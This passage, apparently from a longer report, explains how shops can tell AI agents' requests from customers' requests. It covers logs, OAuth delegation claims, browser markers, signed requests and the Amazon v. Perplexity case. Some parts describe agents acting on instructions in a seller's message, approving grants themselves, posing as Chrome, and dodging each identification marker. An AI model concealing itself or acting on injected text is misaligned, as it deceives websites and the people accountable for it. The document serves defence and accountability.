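Withdrawing access stops new requests but does not reverse earlier ones. If the agent has already returned order 1043, the customer has to ask the shop to cancel the return. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking a credential does not cancel a request the service has already received. After a timeout, the customer may not know whether the return went through and can find out only from the shop's records.

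Revoking access does not recover data that has already been copied. The Drift intruder searched the stolen Salesforce records for passwords and keys to other systems, so revoking the Drift tokens did not end the risk. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the text of its stolen support cases, where customers could have pasted them while asking for help. It found no sign of misuse but replaced them all.

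An agent can also leave behind new ways into the account. If it approved another OAuth client, that client's grant may survive a logout and a password change. An API key or webhook may also keep working after the credential that created it is gone. The customer therefore has to check the account's connected apps, keys and webhooks as well as its orders. Salesloft had to do similar work on its GitHub account, where the intruder had added a guest user and set up automated workflows. It replaced secrets and also stopped using personal access tokens and outside collaborators.

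## Telling the agent's actions from the user's

A customer who checks the account after an incident may find a return they do not remember requesting. To find out who requested it, the shop has to look in its logs. If the return of order 1042 came through the customer's browser, the entry might look like this:

```text
2026-12-05T15:12:40Z  POST /orders/1042/return  200
  account=customer-58213  session=8f3a...  ip=203.0.113.24
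  user_agent="Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) ... Chrome/..."
```

If a desktop assistant made the same return through the tool server, the entry could contain more:

```text
2026-12-05T15:12:40Z  tools/call start_return order_id=1042  200
  sub=customer-58213  scope=returns:create  ip=203.0.113.24
  client_id=https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json
```

The first entry shows that the request carried a valid login for customer 58213. The customer may have pressed the button, an agent may have pressed it or called the in-page tool, or a thief may have used a copied cookie. The network address might expose the thief, but it is little help in detecting an agent on the customer's own computer. Timing is also weak evidence. Loading twelve pages in four seconds suggests a program, but a slow agent leaves no such trace. An agent with its own browser and login is easier to identify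 because its requests have a different session number, but the customer may have used that browser too.

The second entry shows that the request carried a token issued to a particular client under this customer's grant. The website's "Return this order" button could not have produced the entry, because the website uses the cookie. The entry doesn't show whether the assistant requested the return because the customer asked for it or because it followed instructions in a seller's message. A thief who had copied the token could also have produced the entry, perhaps from a different address.

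### Impersonation and delegation

RFC 8693, a 2020 OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes two ways of acting for someone. In impersonation, the acting party uses the other's identity, and the service cannot tell them apart. In delegation, the acting party keeps its own identity, and the service can see that it is acting for someone else. An agent that uses the customer's cookie is impersonating the customer in this technical sense, even if the customer agreed to it.

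*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the login standards body OpenID Foundation, recommends replacing impersonation with delegation because agents that look like their users leave gaps in accountability. Earlier that year, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) said a service should be able to verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has the necessary permission.

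The cookie identifies an account but verifies none of the three. An ordinary access token verifies the second, and the third to the extent that its scopes cover it. It verifies the first only if the shop already knows that the client is an agent, because a conventional order-tracking app would receive the same kind of token.

This information can help prevent mistakes as well as assign blame. South and colleagues describe a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's credentials. The portal gives it the whole patient record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only read text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video. The doctor overlooks the standard caveat. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have prompted a person to review the video.

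Three claims, or named values in a token, can separate the parties:

| Claim | Whom it names | In the return of order 1042 |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | The user whose account it is | `customer-58213` |
| `client_id`, or `azp` (authorized party) on some servers | The application that obtained the token | Example Assistant's web address |
| `act` (actor) | The party now acting for the subject | The agent, if the authorization server records it separately |

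The third claim comes from RFC 8693, and ordinary OAuth logins don't produce it. A draft extension, *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, would add it. The assistant names the agent in a `requested_actor` parameter when it sends the customer to the approval page, so the page can show which agent will act. When the assistant exchanges the one-time code, it also sends an `actor_token`, a credential that proves the agent's identity. The resulting token might contain:

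```json
{
  "sub": "customer-58213",
  "azp": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "scope": "returns:create",
  "act": { "sub": "returns-agent-7" }
}
```

A company that runs twenty agents inside one application could then tell them apart in its logs and block one without blocking the rest. The extra name is only as reliable as the process that gave the agent its credential.

The extension appeared in 2025 as an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which expires after six months unless someone renews it. In April 2026, *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) still described on-behalf-of flows as proposed. MCP's August roadmap likewise treats agents with their own identities as future work.

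### How far a token identifies the agent

Even all three claims would leave much about the return unknown. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of identity that people often confuse: the trained model, the agent (a model configured with instructions and tools), the running process, and the authority delegated by a person or organisation. An OAuth token represents the last of these. One agent can run as thousands of processes at once, and one model can power many different agents.

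| Question about the return | What an ordinary token records | Where else the answer might be |
|---|---|---|
| Whose account was it? | `sub` | |
| Which application made the call? | `client_id` | |
| Which copy of the application? | Usually nothing, because copies can share an ID | A separate key or certificate for each copy |
| Which model chose the call? | Nothing | The assistant's own records |
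| Which text led to the call? | Nothing | The conversation and the pages the agent read |

The last row matters most to a customer who disputes a return, and the shop usually has no access to those records. The assistant's maker does, but it may have an interest in the outcome, and the records may contain private conversations. PAuth would be an exception, because the shop would hold the task the customer signed.

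The name of the application can also be unreliable, especially if the client registered itself. South calls the clients created by open registration anonymous.

The record of the customer's approval is also uncertain evidence, because an agent may have clicked "approve", as Hossen's did. The tool server's log may then identify the client correctly, but the evidence that the customer approved the grant is still a session entry that either the customer or the agent could have produced.

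Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If ten agents share one key, the service can't use it to tell their calls apart in its log.

### When another service is involved

If the shop's tool server calls another service, such as the courier that collects the parcel, it uses its own token, so the courier's log may name only the shop. An investigator at the courier would have to ask the shop which customer and assistant were behind the booking.

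RFC 8693 can preserve the chain by placing one `act` claim inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "customer-58213",
  "aud": "https://api.courier.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://mcp.shop.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the shop's tool server, which is calling now, and the inner `act` identifies the assistant that called before it. Under the standard, a service bases access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as information only. The courier can therefore use the inner `act` to trace a booking, but not as a reason to refuse it.

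This works only if the courier trusts whoever issued the token to have recorded the earlier steps accurately. That trust is manageable inside one company but much harder to establish between a shop, a courier and an assistant's maker. In October 2025, South found that tool servers often relied on custom arrangements when calling other services. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, but they found no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain.

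### Marking an agent's requests in a browser session

A shop that accepts agents in the customer's session could still try to distinguish their requests from the customer's. The oldest marker is the user-agent string, a short text that identifies the browser or other program making the request. A site can use it to recognise programs that send an accurate string, but any program can send Chrome's string instead.

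WebMCP offers a marker for forms that double as tools. In the version Google previewed in February 2026, the event that fires when a form is submitted has a flag called `agentInvoked`. The flag exists only inside the page, so the shop's script has to copy it into the request, for example through a hidden field named `via`:

```js
form.addEventListener("submit", event => {
  form.elements.via.value = event.agentInvoked ? "tool" : "unmarked";
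});
```

The second value is "unmarked" rather than "customer" because an agent can fill in the form with simulated clicks and typing, which does not use the tool and so does not set the flag. The flag is also undefined in browsers without the feature. When an agent does use the tool, by default it only fills in the form and the customer presses the button, so a yes-or-no flag cannot record which of them chose the order number.

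For tools written in JavaScript, the shop can have the `execute` function send its request to a separate address, such as `/agent/orders/1042/return`, while the button keeps the ordinary one. The log then separates tool calls from clicks on the page, and the shop can apply stricter rules to the tool calls. But the customer's cookie works at both addresses, so an agent that clicks the button leaves the same log entry as the customer, and any other script in the page can send a request to the agent address.

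Signed requests give better evidence. The agent's maker publishes a public key on its website and signs each request with the matching private key. In the IETF's work on this, known as Web Bot Auth, the return might look like this:

```http
POST /orders/1042/return HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Cookie: session=8f3ac1...
Signature-Agent: "https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@target-uri" "signature-agent");
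  created=1796483560;expires=1796483620;keyid="pK3v...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mZ8q...:
```

The shop fetches the public key from `assistant.example` and checks the signature. The signature covers the method and the full address, so nobody can reuse it for a request for order 1043. If it covered only the host name, someone who intercepted it could attach it to a different request to the shop until it expired a minute later.

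How far a website can trust the signature depends on where the agent runs. A cloud browser can keep the private key on its maker's servers. An agent on the customer's computer has to either store a key there, where other programs may steal it, or send each request to the maker for signing. Even a valid signature shows only which key signed the request, not whether the customer asked for the return.

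All of these markers depend on cooperation, though to different degrees:

| Marker | What it shows when present | How a dishonest agent can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | What the program calls itself | Send an ordinary browser's string |
| `agentInvoked`, copied by the page | Someone submitted the form through the tool | Fill in the form by clicking and typing |
| Separate tool address | The request went to the tool's address | Use the ordinary button |
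| Signature | The holder of the maker's key signed the request | Leave the signature out |
| `client_id` in an access token | The authorization server issued the token to this client | Use the browser session instead |

An agent can't forge another maker's signature without the key, so the shop can give privileges to signed requests, such as letting a known assistant return several orders at once. But an agent can also leave out its signature, so the shop can't assume that every unsigned request comes from a person. It can't refuse all unsigned requests either, because customers' ordinary browsers don't sign theirs. The tool server, by contrast, can refuse any return that arrives without a token.

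In a browser session, controls that apply only to agents, such as Hossen's gate, would miss an undisclosed one.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Developers have a practical reason not to identify their agents to websites, because a site that can recognise an agent can also block it. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity came into conflict over this. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in the user's logged-in Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

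In Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter dated 31 October, Amazon's lawyer objected to the agents' covert access to its marketplace. Amazon sued Perplexity days later. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that the complaint alleged Comet sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome.

Perplexity argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*. By this argument, a customer who may buy something on Amazon may also have software buy it. Amazon compared agents to food delivery and travel companies, which identify themselves to the businesses they order from and accept a refusal. Critics suspected Amazon of a commercial motive, since it has its own shopping assistant. Amazon's comparison fits an agent that places orders from its maker's servers better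 than one that presses buttons in the customer's browser, and this difference mattered in court.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She did not consider the user's permission enough, and Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet enters accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

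On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals ruling on how such laws apply to AI agents. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions. The user's browser then sends the requests to Amazon. The law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorization. The court read "whoever" as referring to a person and regarded the assistant as a tool.

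The court did not decide that a user's permission generally overrides a website's refusal. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result could differ for an agent with greater autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. An agent that calls an in-page tool from the customer's browser resembles Comet on the second point, whereas a cloud browser sends its requests from its maker's computers. The court also assessed only Amazon's likelihood of success, and the case went back to the lower court.

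An OAuth grant directly addresses Judge Chesney's distinction between the user's permission and the website's authorization. The customer approves the client, and the shop's authorization server decides whether to issue the token. A session cookie records the customer's login but not whether the shop allows the agent, which is left to the shop's terms of use.

Those terms may now matter more, because the Ninth Circuit left websites free to enforce them. Ropes & Gray cites LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ, in which the Ninth Circuit rejected LinkedIn's CFAA argument but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended when both sides accepted a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

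Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September, which left the ruling in place.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. Any error about what those servers do could be important, because the August ruling depended on their never contacting Amazon directly. By late September, Perplexity was no longer under the injunction, but Amazon's claims were still pending.

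In the same week, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that access by an unauthorized agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords because it uses them from secure storage. If Muse does not identify itself, Amazon must have recognised it by other signs, such as network addresses or patterns of behaviour. A shop that relies on such signs will probably miss some agents and block some customers by mistake.
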